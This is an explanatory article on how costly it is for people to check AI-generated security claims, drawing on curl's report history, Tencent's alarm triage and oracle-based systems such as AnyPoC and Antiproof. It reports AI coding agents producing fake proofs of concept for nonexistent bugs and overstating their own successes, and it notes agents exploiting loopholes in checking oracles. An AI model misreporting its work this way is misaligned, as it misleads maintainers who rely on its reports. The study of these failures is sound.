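# Which security judgments people can check cheaply, and which they cannot

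## What checking a security claim involves and how its cost is counted

A security claim is a statement about the safety of a computer system. It may be that a program has a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the system's owner meant to prevent. Other examples are that a fix works, that a file is malicious, that an alarm reflects a real break-in, that a given group was behind an attack (known as attribution), or that a search found nothing. AI systems now make all these kinds of claims, and a person then has to decide whether to rewrite the code, delete the file, call the police or carry on.

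Security claims arrive faster than people can examine them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them to search open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse and that volunteers often maintain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the company's public dashboard counted 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November 2026, of which outside reviewers had examined 6,376. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. Triage is the first human assessment of whether a report or alarm is real, whether it is new, and how serious it is. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had named human validation as the bottleneck. Valsorda, who used to lead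 the security team of the Go programming language, likewise writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that finding possible flaws is now easy and the hard part is telling which ones are real. Wolf and Cochran, in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

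The generation-verification gap is the difference between the work needed to produce an answer and the work needed to check it. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one in a large network can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it and ticking off the points. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this as a test task because computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that the gap exists there. Language model researchers often use the same term for a difference in accuracy. In *The Future of Facts*, for instance, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare how often a model can name the capital of France with how often it can correctly judge someone else's answer. The two measures can differ because a checker may be very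 accurate but too slow to be useful.

Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI work that they could not easily do or judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills the task needs. In an older definition, Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) stressed that human attention is limited. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, and expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers well before its difficulty does. They are writing about AI research, but the dashboard figures above fit the description. People disagree about how much easier it is in general to check work than to produce it, and a single line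 of code shows why the answer depends on the claim.

### One line of code and two claims about it

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and computes the middle as (low + high) / 2. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) explained why this harmless-looking line is wrong.

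The addition can go wrong because an ordinary whole number in the programming language Java cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In a list of 1,500,000,001 entries, at positions 0 to 1,500,000,000, the first middle is 750,000,000. If the entry lies in the upper half, low becomes 750,000,001. Adding that to 1,500,000,000 should give 2,250,000,001, but the computer stores −2,044,967,295. Half of that is a position about a billion places before the start of the list, so Java stops with an error.

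Anyone can confirm that the line has a flaw by running the program on the long list and watching it fail, without understanding binary search or trusting Bloch. The list is a witness, which is evidence that settles a claim when somebody runs a fixed procedure on it. Java's error message serves as the oracle, the procedure for deciding whether a test run had the claimed result.

The claim that the line has no flaw is an absence claim, a claim that something is not there. One failing input would disprove it, but passing inputs prove it only if they include every possible input. The faulty line gives right answers on lists of ten, a thousand or a million entries, so a tester could see nothing but successes for years and still be wrong. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Its example was a circuit for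 multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Computers are faster now, but the midpoint line allows about 2^61 pairs of positions, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would still need some 73 years.

It is sometimes possible to show that a program has no bugs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input when there are few enough of them. Dijkstra's own remedy was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. But such reasoning can also miss a bug, as the midpoint line shows. Bloch reports that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved a version of the program correct in a textbook and then tested it. Bentley described the line as setting the middle to the average of the two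 positions, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but not of the ones a computer stores. In 2008 Bloch had to amend his own repair for C and C++, because a reader had noticed that the C standard did not guarantee its result. Showing that a real system with millions of lines of code has no bugs is harder still.

### What makes one check cheaper than another

The effort needed to check a security claim depends largely on whether the claim has a witness, whether a trusted oracle exists, how much context the checker needs, and whether anyone ever learns the true answer.

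For a software flaw, the witness is usually a proof of concept (PoC), a script, input or command sequence that triggers the claimed flaw. With a PoC, the checker mostly has to set up the right version of the program and run the PoC against it. Without one, the checker must read the code and work out whether the flaw could occur, which is close to repeating the discovery. Some claims, such as a claim about who ordered an attack, have no witness that could settle them the way a list of 1.5 billion entries settles the question about the midpoint.

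Running a witness helps little without an oracle, a person or tool that can tell a bad outcome from a normal one. Crashes and memory errors are easy to judge because a detector can report them whatever the program is for. Logic flaws are harder. A web service can show one customer another customer's invoice without crashing or reporting an error, and only someone who knows the rules about invoices can tell that the result is wrong. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, note that such authorization errors often leave no pattern for a reusable tool to look for, because they depend on who may do what in a particular application. An oracle can also be too weak. Developers often judge a fix by running the project's tests, which cover only what their writers thought of. Researchers therefore call a fix that passes the available tests a "plausible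 patch", whether or not it is correct.

Context is what the checker has to know beyond the claim itself. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes an AI scanner that rated a line of code as critical because it inserts text into a database query, a common way for attackers to slip in their own commands. The scanner described the line accurately, but the text was a fixed value in the program that no outsider could change, so the line could not be attacked. Context also includes a project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and conditions it means to defend against. The midpoint bug, for instance, is a vulnerability only if an attacker can make the program search a very long list and gain something from the failure. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, writes in *High volume AI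 vulnerability reports* (2026) that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

Ground truth is the real answer, which people can use to score a judgment if they ever learn the answer. A crash reveals it in seconds, but Bloch's own copy of the midpoint line sat in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. A reviewer who had approved it in the meantime would have seemed to be right. For some claims, people never learn the answer. Without answers to score against, nobody can find out how good a checker is. To address this problem, Bowman and colleagues have non-experts supervise a model on a task they could not do alone, then have experts who can judge the task properly grade the outcome.

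### The arithmetic of many claims

Suppose that each check costs c and that a share p of the claims is right. Checking N claims then costs Nc and confirms Np of them, so each confirmed claim costs

Nc / Np = c / p.

If a check takes one hour and half the claims are right, a reviewer spends two hours on average for each claim confirmed. If one claim in ten is right, the reviewer spends ten hours, nine of them on wrong claims.

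Here p is the precision of whatever produced the claims, meaning the share of its positive claims that are right. Recall is the share of the real cases that it found. The ratio c/p doesn't measure recall, and a scanner can reach high precision by reporting only obvious cases. AI vulnerability programmes usually publish precision under the name "true-positive rate". EconoTimes reported that, on Anthropic's dashboard, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they examined, or 94.2%. At that rate, c/p is barely more than c. But reviewers had examined only a sixth of the candidates, and precision among the remaining 31,590 might be higher or lower.

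Pesoli and colleagues use the same ratio but add the cost of generating the claims. They apply it to a campaign in which Anthropic submitted 112 reports about the Firefox browser, of which 22 counted as vulnerabilities. That makes p 19.6%, or 5.1 reports for each accepted vulnerability. Nobody published the hours spent checking, so they assume half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. This gives a checking cost of $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability, a tenfold range that comes entirely from uncertainty about c. They present the result as a sensitivity check, not a measurement.

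The simple formula also assumes that right and wrong claims take equally long to check. If a right claim takes *a* hours and a wrong one takes *b* hours, each confirmed claim takes *a* + *b*(1 − *p*)/*p* hours on average. Suppose one claim in ten is right (*p* = 0.1) and takes four hours to confirm. If a checker can reject a wrong claim in 15 minutes, the total is 4 + 9 × 0.25 = 6.25 hours. If each wrong claim takes two hours to refute, the total is 22 hours. Polish in wrong claims therefore matters a good deal, because it makes them slower to refute. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes this shift: good writing used to go with careful analysis, but now triagers must work out whether a well-structured report corresponds to an actual flaw.

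So far the checker has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the checker accepts right claims at rate s and wrong claims at rate f. The share of accepted claims that are right is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

which is a form of Bayes' theorem. Take a checker who accepts 90% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones, and give that checker 1,000 claims at a time.

| Share of claims that are right (p) | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are right |
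|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The checker is equally skilled in all three rows and wrongly rejects a tenth of the real claims in each. The rows differ in the claims being checked, and in the last row more than nine in ten of the "confirmed" claims are false.

If s and f are equal, the expression equals p, and the accepted reports are no better than the original set. Someone who judges reports by tone and layout may now be close to this position. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes a similar loss in scientific publishing, where AI has weakened the rough filter that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to provide. Evidence from one vendor, Contrast Security, suggests that using more AI to do the checking helps only in part. The company had a panel of three models vote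 on scanner findings. The panel confirmed 14.9% of them, and security engineers found that half of those were still false positives.

### A $315 scan

The slides by Stenberg quote another of Contrast Security's examples, which puts a price on c. The company ran a simple scan with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 over a business application of 1.8 million lines. It took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. Contrast then allowed 30 minutes of a security engineer's time to triage each finding:

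3,560 findings × 0.5 hours = 1,780 hours

1,780 hours × $72 = $128,160

The hourly rate is a yearly cost of $150,000 divided by about 2,080 working hours. The scan produced roughly ten months of full-time review work for one engineer, not counting fixes. Each finding cost $36 to review, compared with about 9 cents to generate.

This figure comes from a vendor, Contrast, which argues on the same page for monitoring software while it runs instead of relying on AI scans. Contrast did not report spending the 1,780 hours; the total assumes half an hour per finding, which the company calls conservative. It also concedes that many of the findings did not deserve triage. An engineer who looked only at the high-severity ones would need 500 hours, or $36,000. But Stenberg says a report to curl takes hours to days of work, and at four hours per finding, the same list would take one person nearly seven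 years.

Contrast doesn't report the precision, p, of this scan, so we can calculate only the cost per finding, c, which is $36. The cost per confirmed flaw is $36/p, which would be $360 if one finding in ten were right and $3,600 if one in a hundred were.

The ratio of labour to fees, about 400 to 1, was so high partly because the scan was basic. Contrast also tried specialised agents that traced data through the code, and found the results much better. It estimated that running them over the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with labour included. A buyer can evidently shift much of the cost from labour to model fees, but it is less clear whether the total falls.

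### Machine time, expert time and delay

Discussions of what a security claim "costs" often run together machine time, expert time and the delay before anyone can know the answer.

The $315 is the cost of machine time. Anyone with money can buy more of it, and both searching and checking use it. CyberScoop quotes Bourzikas, of the internet company Cloudflare, complaining that dismissing each speculative finding takes both human attention and tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for their models.

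Expert time is harder to expand. Ma observes that an author sets out an argument once, but everyone who needs to verify it must spend effort checking it, and that a field copes only as long as the effort per check, multiplied by the number of claims, stays within its collective capacity. The dollar figures can also mislead about who bears the burden. Pesoli and colleagues point out that maintainers of open-source projects often do this work unpaid, on nights and weekends, so their hours are never invoiced.

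Some of the delay comes from candidates waiting for review. Between 26 August and 2 November 2026, the number of Anthropic's candidates that outside firms had reviewed rose from 5,008 to 6,376, or about 20 a day. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, though hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait. Other delay is deliberate, because people who find a flaw normally keep the details private while the maintainers prepare a fix. Until the details are published, an outsider has little to check. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut Anthropic's period of secrecy from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest.

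Sometimes a flaw can't be found by testing until the inputs that expose it arise in practice. Bloch remarks that a list of a billion entries was inconceivable in the 1980s, when Bentley's book came out. By 2006 such lists were common at Google, and a program that had passed its tests for two decades could fail immediately on one of them.

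## Checking that a reported flaw exists

A flaw report usually gives a maintainer a title, some paragraphs of explanation and sometimes a file to run. In *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that when curl receives a report, he verifies the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code, and writes a public advisory, all while corresponding with the reporter and the rest of curl's security team. The later work is pointless until he has confirmed that the program misbehaves as described. The effort needed to confirm this depends mostly on what the reporter attached.

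### A report that comes with a crashing input

Suppose someone reports that an image library writes outside its own memory when it opens a certain malformed picture, and attaches the picture. The maintainer builds the version named in the report with a memory-error detector turned on, opens the picture with the library's ordinary command, and reads the detector's output.

Programs in C and C++ allocate memory in blocks, and neither language prevents them from writing past the end of one. If a program writes 17 bytes to a 16-byte block, the last byte goes into whatever memory is next to the block. The program may crash at once, crash an hour later in unrelated code, or keep running with a damaged value.

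A detector such as AddressSanitizer makes the outcome far more predictable. When developers build the program with it, the compiler adds a check before each read and write. The detector keeps a map of the bytes that the program may currently use. It marks a strip on either side of every block as forbidden, and marks the whole block as forbidden once the program frees it. The seventeenth byte falls in a forbidden strip, so the detector immediately stops the program and prints the kind of error, the line of code that made the write, and the place where the program obtained the block.

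*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes these detectors as the most widely deployed bug oracles. They also make fuzzing possible, in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that fuzzing campaigns can find tens of thousands of bugs without anyone verifying them by hand, because crashes and detectors confirm them. Anthropic's researchers began their search of open-source code with memory corruption for the same reason.

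The maintainer still has to confirm that the error happened in the program that users run. A reporter can trigger a detector by writing a test program that calls a function deep inside the library with values the library would never pass. The detector then reports a real error, but the mistake may be in the test program. To rule this out, the maintainer checks that the list of function calls leading to the error, which the detector also prints, starts at a public entry point.

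The maintainer learns much less if the detector prints nothing, because it checks only the code that this input reached. It can also miss a stray write that lands past the forbidden strip, in another block that is in use.

### A report with nothing to run

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and raise an alarm wherever a known kind of mistake looks possible. An alarm gives a line and a type of bug but no input that triggers the bug, so a person has to work out whether it can happen. For example, a tool might flag a line that divides a total by a count because the count might be zero. A developer can confirm the bug by finding one route through the program on which the count is zero, but to dismiss the alarm they have to check that every place that calls this code rules out a zero.

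The best figures on how long this check takes come from Tencent, the Chinese internet company. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 433 alarms that Tencent's own analyser raised on its advertising software. The company's reviewers found that 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. Nobody timed the readings, but two developers and three code reviewers interviewed for the paper estimated that one reading takes about ten minutes. A second person also reads any alarm that the first reader calls false, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes and a real one about ten.

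On those figures each confirmed bug costs

10 + 20 × 328/105 ≈ 72 minutes.

In everyday use, confirming a bug probably took longer. The researchers had dropped many false alarms because the surrounding code was missing, and they estimate that more than 90% of alarms are false when those are included. At exactly 90%, there are nine false alarms for each real bug, so confirming one bug takes 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 minutes, 180 of them spent on false alarms.

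Du and colleagues then tried using AI models to filter out false alarms before reviewers saw them. Their best method gave the model the conditions that static analysis had extracted from the code and had it judge whether the program could ever reach the bug. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, at no more than 12 cents and about a minute per alarm. It also discarded between 12% and 25% of the real bugs, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4, which discarded the fewest, reviewers would have read about 112 alarms instead of 433 and would never have seen about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how serious the bugs are. Tencent has every dismissed alarm read twice because it doesn't want to miss any real bugs.

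Checking a flaw in a program's logic takes the same kind of tracing, often through more of the code. Shakevsky and colleagues give the example of GNU InetUtils telnetd, a remote-login program that let outsiders log in as administrator without a password and left more than 212,000 devices exposed. The flaw involved no memory error, so a memory-error detector would not have caught it.

*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in rConfig, a web application whose download page would serve files from outside its intended folder. The public advisory named the affected component but gave no steps to reproduce the problem. Other pages in the application used a component that prevents this mistake, and a reader who noticed it could easily assume, wrongly, that it covered the download page too. The researchers' AI agents, working without the advisory, found the faulty code but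 were misled by the protective component and never showed that an attacker could reach the flaw.

Advisories like this one are common. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, and Oke and colleagues estimate from a sample that about half included no proof that the flaw could be exploited.

The available times for complete security reports are again people's own estimates. An ImageMagick maintainer estimated that reading and understanding one report takes 30 minutes to an hour, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Stenberg's estimate of hours to days for a report to curl also includes deciding whether a real bug is a vulnerability.

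### How curl's reports changed

In May 2025 somebody reported a "novel exploit" in curl's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) retells the story from a talk by Stenberg. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test set-up, and a transcript of a session in GDB, a tool for inspecting running programs. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was made up. Stenberg said he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and wasted far too long on it.

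A maintainer could refute part of that report in seconds by searching the source code for the function's name. The debugger session was more misleading because it looked like the result of a check. But a printed session is only text, and it becomes evidence when the maintainer repeats the run and sees the same result.

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, at rates from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time the scheme ended. In earlier years, somewhat over 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. The share fell below 5% from the start of 2025, so the team had to examine more than 20 reports for each real flaw. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* puts the share of obvious AI junk at roughly 20% by the middle of that year. Most of the wrong reports were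 therefore not obvious junk, and Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many of the people who wrote them.

He tried several simple filters before giving up on the payments. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Asking reporters questions had been an easy way to test their claims, but that stopped working too. Brockmeier describes the polite apologies he got in reply, evidently written by a chatbot and passed along by a person. Other projects have the same problem. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, as saying that many reporters now don't know enough about their own findings to answer maintainers' questions.

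The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Fewer reports came in for a few weeks, but from about March the team received a different kind of report, long, detailed and mostly sound. These came at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. About halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg's slides from October still showed a low share of junk reports.

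It is unclear how much the end of the bounty contributed to this. It removed a reason to invent flaws, which may explain why the junk reports didn't return. But it doesn't easily explain why good reports became more numerous than ever when nobody was paying for them. Better AI tools are the more likely cause. Stenberg also mentions in his slides that people who run the same tools over the same code send duplicate reports, which supports this explanation.

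Higher-quality reports take longer to assess, according to the slides, so the improvement did not lighten Stenberg's work. A maintainer can reject a report about a non-existent function as soon as a search fails to find it, but has to follow a competent report to the end. The number of reports and the time each one takes both rose. Stenberg spends almost all his days on the list, and writes that he may soon have to cut his hours.

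### Agents that check their own reports

Since a PoC makes a report much easier to check, one remedy is to have an AI agent try to write a PoC for every report and discard the reports for which it fails. To test how well this works, Zhao and colleagues assembled 192 reports, half true and half false, about seven large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. They gave every report to two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and told each to produce a working PoC or say that it was impossible. Then they inspected every PoC by hand.

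Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%. In each of these cases, the agent presented something as a proof of concept for a bug that did not exist, instead of saying that producing one was impossible.

Zhao and colleagues sort the bad PoCs into three kinds:

- The script is a free-standing program that imitates the software in question and never runs the code said to be faulty. It demonstrates a bug in the imitation.
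- The script does run the real software, but through internal functions, with invalid data or in an unrealistic set-up, although a real bug of that sort would show itself in normal use.
- The script stops with an error that has nothing to do with the reported bug.

Each of these can fill a screen with error messages, and someone who only glances at the output would think the bug was confirmed. The person checking has to find out which program ran, how it was started, and whether the error matches the claim.

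The researchers' own system, AnyPoC, splits the job among three agents. An analyser first reads the code and checks the report's factual statements. A generator then writes a proof of concept (PoC), runs it and saves the output. The third agent, a checker, sees the report, the PoC and the saved output, but not the generator's reasoning. It writes down what signal the bug should produce, reruns the PoC in a fresh environment and looks for that signal. In one example, the report concerned a 64-bit number converted to 32 bits. The checker ran the PoC in several settings, never saw the expected error, and rejected it.

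| System | Model | False AI-written reports rejected (of 48) | False human-submitted reports rejected (of 48) | True reports given a valid PoC (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 43 |
| AnyPoC | Opus 4.5 | 42 | 40 | 62 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 8 | 47 |
| AnyPoC | GPT-5.2-Codex | 45 | 47 | 61 |

Overall, AnyPoC rejected 85% of the false reports with Claude's model and 96% with OpenAI's. Half of this test favoured AnyPoC, because the 48 false AI-written reports were a random sample of those it had already rejected in an earlier run and the researchers had then confirmed to be false. The human-submitted reports, which came from the projects' public bug trackers, are a fairer test. AnyPoC rejected 83% and 98% of those, against 6% and 17% for the plain agents, so the sampling does not explain the result.

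Re-running the PoC accounts for few of AnyPoC's rejections. On average, the analyser made 72% of them before a PoC existed, the generator stopped trying to write a PoC for another 21%, and the final checker made the remaining 7.5%. The analyser rejected one report that an operation in Wasmtime, a program for running portable code, had undefined results under the rules of the Rust language. It compared two versions of Rust's documentation and found that the rule had changed. So careful reading identified most of the false reports, but it depends on judgment and can go wrong.

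AnyPoC also wrongly rejected 28 of the 96 true reports with one model and 33 with the other, so about a quarter of the reports it rejected were true. Human-submitted reports were again harder, and AnyPoC found a valid PoC for only 24 of the 48 true ones with one model and 26 with the other.

As with the midpoint bug, one working example establishes a flaw, but a failed attempt to produce one does not rule the flaw out. The agent may have been unable to build the software, lacked the right hardware or given up too early. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that a valid proof of concept implies a valid report, but that a valid report may not have a proof of concept that anyone can produce. A maintainer can therefore use such a system to decide what to read first with little risk, but deleting every report it rejects will discard reports of real flaws.

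A PoC from AnyPoC gives the person checking a report stronger evidence that the flaw exists than one from Claude Code. With the same model, 62 of AnyPoC's 82 PoCs were valid (76%), compared with 23% of Claude Code's. AnyPoC cost about twice as much, at $5.02 a report against $2.42, so the researchers also ran Claude Code twice to even out the spending. The second run raised the number of true reports with a valid PoC from 43 to 56, but it left people with 366 PoCs to inspect, compared with 82 from AnyPoC.

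Three of the researchers then used AnyPoC on roughly 2,700 AI-written reports about twelve programs and found 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of them and fixed 92 by the time the paper appeared. Many of these bugs cause no crash. One bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine gave correct results but always computed them slowly. The PoC showed this by timing two nearly identical loops, one of which took 165 milliseconds and the other 5. Developers said two further reports described intended behaviour. A PoC cannot settle that kind of disagreement, because running a program doesn't show what its developers meant it to do.

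### Reviewing the oracle instead of the report

Even with AnyPoC, a person must still read the PoCs one at a time at the end. Two later systems, Antiproof and Ulysses, are designed to have experts carefully examine the oracle once instead, so that a machine can then apply it to any number of reports.

Both rely on planted secrets. To test a claim that an outsider can read private files on a server, the oracle stores a long random value in a file on a test copy of the server, where no outsider should be able to see it. An AI agent then tries to demonstrate the flaw over the network. If it returns the value, it has read the file, since the chance of guessing the value is negligible. The oracle compares the two values without evaluating the agent's explanation. Shakevsky and colleagues describe similar tests for other things an attacker might gain, such as running code on the server or getting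 past a login. Google already accepts reports about the Linux kernel through a scheme of this kind, called kernelCTF.

One oracle can work for many types of flaw, because it checks only what the attacker obtained, not how. Experts have to review the oracle once, and each test environment once for each configuration of the target software. If that takes 40 hours and the oracle is used on 1,000 candidate flaws, the review averages 2.4 minutes per flaw, while a person needs half an hour or more to read a single report.

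Shakevsky and colleagues ran Antiproof on 50 widely used open-source projects totaling 136 million lines of code. It produced 17,574 candidate flaws. It built a test that crashed a specially instrumented copy of the program for 1,212 of these, and a proof that passed an exploitability oracle for 510. The whole scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 per accepted proof, not counting the experts' time. The share of crashes that led to a usable attack varied widely between projects. In the FreeBSD operating system, 180 candidates passed the crash test and 3 passed the exploitability test, compared with 34 and 32 in the web server Tomcat.

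The researchers picked only 100 findings to review manually before telling the maintainers, because they lacked time for more. When they wrote the paper, they had received 12 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The 510 are therefore proofs that an oracle accepted, and maintainers had not yet seen most of them. The other 17,064 candidates cannot be counted as harmless, because, as the paper states, a rejected proof shows only that this particular proof failed.

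Ulysses applies the same idea to web applications. Oke and colleagues first measured how well agents judge their own success, using artificial test cases with known answers. When the full system judged its own attacks, 42% of the successes it claimed were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. With the oracle deciding, the paper reports 100% "by construction", because only the oracle can declare a success, so that figure is only as reliable as the oracle. On 25 real advisories about web applications, Ulysses produced accepted proofs for 10 with the advisory and for 4 without it.

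A reviewer who misreads a report gets one verdict wrong, but an oracle with a loophole will pass every claim that uses it, and AI agents that try thousands of approaches are likely to find it. One of Antiproof's tests checks whether an attacker can trick a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. The oracle gives the agent a secret and checks whether it arrives at a listening post. If the agent could send the secret there directly, it could "prove" the flaw in any server, so the oracle has to confirm that the server sent it. Ulysses guards against the same trick by running the agent on a separate machine whose network settings block it from reaching the listening posts.

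The test environment can also be wrong. Antiproof's agents infer from a project's documentation how people normally install it. If they get this wrong, the oracle may confirm an attack that works only on the test copy, or miss one that works everywhere else, so Shakevsky and colleagues review every environment by hand. They also concede that some systems are hard to imitate, such as those that depend on special hardware or another company's login service.

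Oke and colleagues note that their oracle is "mechanism blind", meaning that it confirms an effect without establishing which flaw produced it. An agent trying to demonstrate the reported flaw may accidentally exploit a different one that exposes the same file, and the oracle will accept the proof. The application is then certainly vulnerable, but the report may still be wrong, and a maintainer who repairs the code it names would leave the actual flaw in place. When Ulysses works from an advisory, it therefore also compares the attacking request with the page and type of input that the advisory describes.

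Neither system covers every kind of flaw. These oracles miss cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another visitor's browser, because it has no effect on the server that they can detect. A new kind of flaw may need a new oracle, which experts would also have to write and review.

### Seven reviewers and 99 reports

In the pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, people still checked every report, but they did so before it reached the maintainers. According to InfoQ (2026), the scanning system, MDASH, uses separate agents to scan the code, debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit what is left. GitHub's security staff then removed more duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers tested the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each before anyone contacted a maintainer. These steps reduced Wolf and Cochran's thousands of raw findings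 to 99 reports.

商傳媒 reports that the manual work took about two days per project, for six projects. If that means two days of one person's time, the 99 reports took 12 working days, or about an hour each. If all seven researchers worked both days, the reports took 84 working days, or nearly seven hours each. Both estimates include time the researchers spent on findings they discarded.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a new release. The other 44 reports could still be correct. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended entirely on how much time the maintainers had.

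## Judging whether a real flaw matters

On 5 November 2026, curl's maintainers received an automated email disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in their program. It came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service for open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), enrolled projects receive the model's reports before any person has reviewed them. The reports curl received were good by the standards of the previous section, because each came with a file that reproduced the problem and many included a suggested patch.

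*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts from the following days. They confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs. The remaining report described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and the change it proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, but only 5 (11%) described a vulnerability.

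A year earlier, AI tools were much worse at finding real problems in curl. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 17 October 2025 that the team had just worked through 809 issues from two other tools and confirmed about 15% of them. The comparison is rough because the tools were different and the earlier ones may have listed weaker suspicions. But the disagreement in November 2026 was much more about whether the bugs mattered than whether they existed.

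Some of that disagreement arose because curl has been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 45 would have passed the old standard. Still, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. He concludes that the reports in this batch were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

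Stenberg also noted in the October slides that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. At four hours per report (Stenberg's range is hours to days), the batch would take 180 hours, or 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability. If every real problem counts as a success, the time falls to about 4.4 hours per success.

### Whether an attacker can reach the flaw

A flaw is reachable if attackers can get their own input to the faulty code under conditions that occur in practice. The best evidence is a working attack from outside. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, says a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

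Without an exploit, someone has to list the conditions an attack needs and judge whether an attacker could meet them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives two examples in which this step changed the result. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic uses to search for vulnerabilities, found both flaws and rated them critical.

The first flaw was in Temporal Server, a program that runs automated business processes. The model described an attacker who could control processes belonging to other users. Temporal's maintainers replied that the attacker would need an area of the system that already held a privileged internal credential, and could affect only processes they already knew about. They scored the flaw's severity at 2.3 out of 10, which is low. The second flaw was in MinIO, a storage system. The attacker needed the system's root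 token, a master credential, and could only read data. An outside security firm rated the flaw's severity high, and MinIO rated it medium.

A reader of the source code can see that a program requires a credential, but often can't see who normally holds it. The maintainers usually know who holds it, but not how each customer has set up the program. Stenberg (2026) writes in *a CVE dispute* that curl leaves customers' setups out of its severity ratings because the team doesn't know how people use the software. A company that runs curl therefore has to work out for itself whether it uses the affected feature and whether outsiders can supply the input. The answer will vary across curl's many billions of installations.

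Stenberg also says that AI tools tend to find problems that no curl user has ever run into. That is a fair reason to give these problems lower priority as bugs, but a weaker reason to give them lower priority as security flaws, because attackers deliberately create situations that ordinary users never meet.

### Whether the project means to prevent it

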